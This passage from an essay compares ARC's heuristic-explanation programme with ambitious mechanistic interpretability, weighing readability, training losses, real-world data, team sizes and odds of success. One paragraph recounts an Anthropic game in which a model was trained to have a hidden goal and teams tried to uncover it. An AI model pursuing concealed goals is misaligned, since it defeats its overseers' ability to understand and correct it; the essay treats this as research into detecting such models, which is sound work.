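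The successes in mathematics therefore help ARC more, at least for now, while general progress in AI agents may help interpretability more. Agents could also take over the reading, which would weaken one of ARC's main advantages. Neither kind of progress provides the missing theory of how to explain what a network has learned. Automation therefore makes the odds of both programmes less certain, but it is only a weak reason to change their ranking.

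### How the two rank

The best argument for ranking ARC higher is that only a computer needs to be able to use its explanations. This is a weaker requirement than human readability, because a computer can store any explanation that a person can read. If large networks have good explanations that are too complicated for people, ARC might still succeed where approaches that need readable explanations fail.

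ARC also has a clearer route from an explanation to a training loss. Supporters of ambitious interpretability have said much less about how to turn a full account of a network into a number that gradient descent can safely lower.

In another respect, though, ARC asks for more, because it needs accurate estimates, whereas a description can be helpful without being precise. Understanding five neurons of the 432-parameter network was not enough to produce an accurate estimate. Nanda's team suspects that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It attributes the field's successes to the clear structure and sees little progress on the rest. If this is right, an account of the clear structure would be useful to an interpretability researcher, but ARC would need to capture the messy heuristics as well.

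Real-world data are a problem for both programmes, but ARC is further from handling them. Its best estimators work on random networks with inputs drawn from a bell curve. Interpretability researchers already study language models processing ordinary text, which they can do because they don't need a mathematical description of everything people might write.

Partial success would also be more useful in interpretability than in ARC's approach. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a game in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and one of the teams using sparse autoencoders won easily. His team later cautioned that the players had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task was closer to searching text than to understanding the model. The game still shows how partial understanding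 can help an investigator, whereas incomplete advice might only give ARC false reassurance.

ARC might still produce something useful along the way. Matolcsi is pessimistic about the full plan but sees a decent chance that the research will yield a neat practical technique, as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders. So far, ARC has mainly produced better estimates for random networks, which are of little use to developers.

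The track records are hard to compare because the two efforts differ in size. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on ARC-style explanations. Nanda puts mechanistic interpretability at a couple of hundred people, though many of them don't pursue full understanding. A small group is more likely to have left good ideas untried. In ARC's account of its agenda, Winer says that ARC could hand off parts of the estimation work to academics, such as extending its methods to transformers. He doesn't think ARC can yet hand off the problem of real data.

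Christiano's ranking seems right for building a tool strong enough to train against, mainly because ARC doesn't need a readable explanation and has a plan for turning an explanation into a loss. But the evidence doesn't support "significantly". ARC's advantage is mostly in the design of its plan, and both programmes depend on people finding good explanations of trained networks, which is doubtful. Interpretability is clearly ahead on the easier goal of making AI somewhat safer, because developers already use some of its methods.

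Ranking the two programmes also does little to show whether to abandon one of them. Suppose ARC has a 10% chance of success, ambitious interpretability has a 5% chance, and both depend on Christiano's two bets, which have a 38% chance of holding. If their remaining difficulties are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13.7%, close to the 15% sum of their separate chances.
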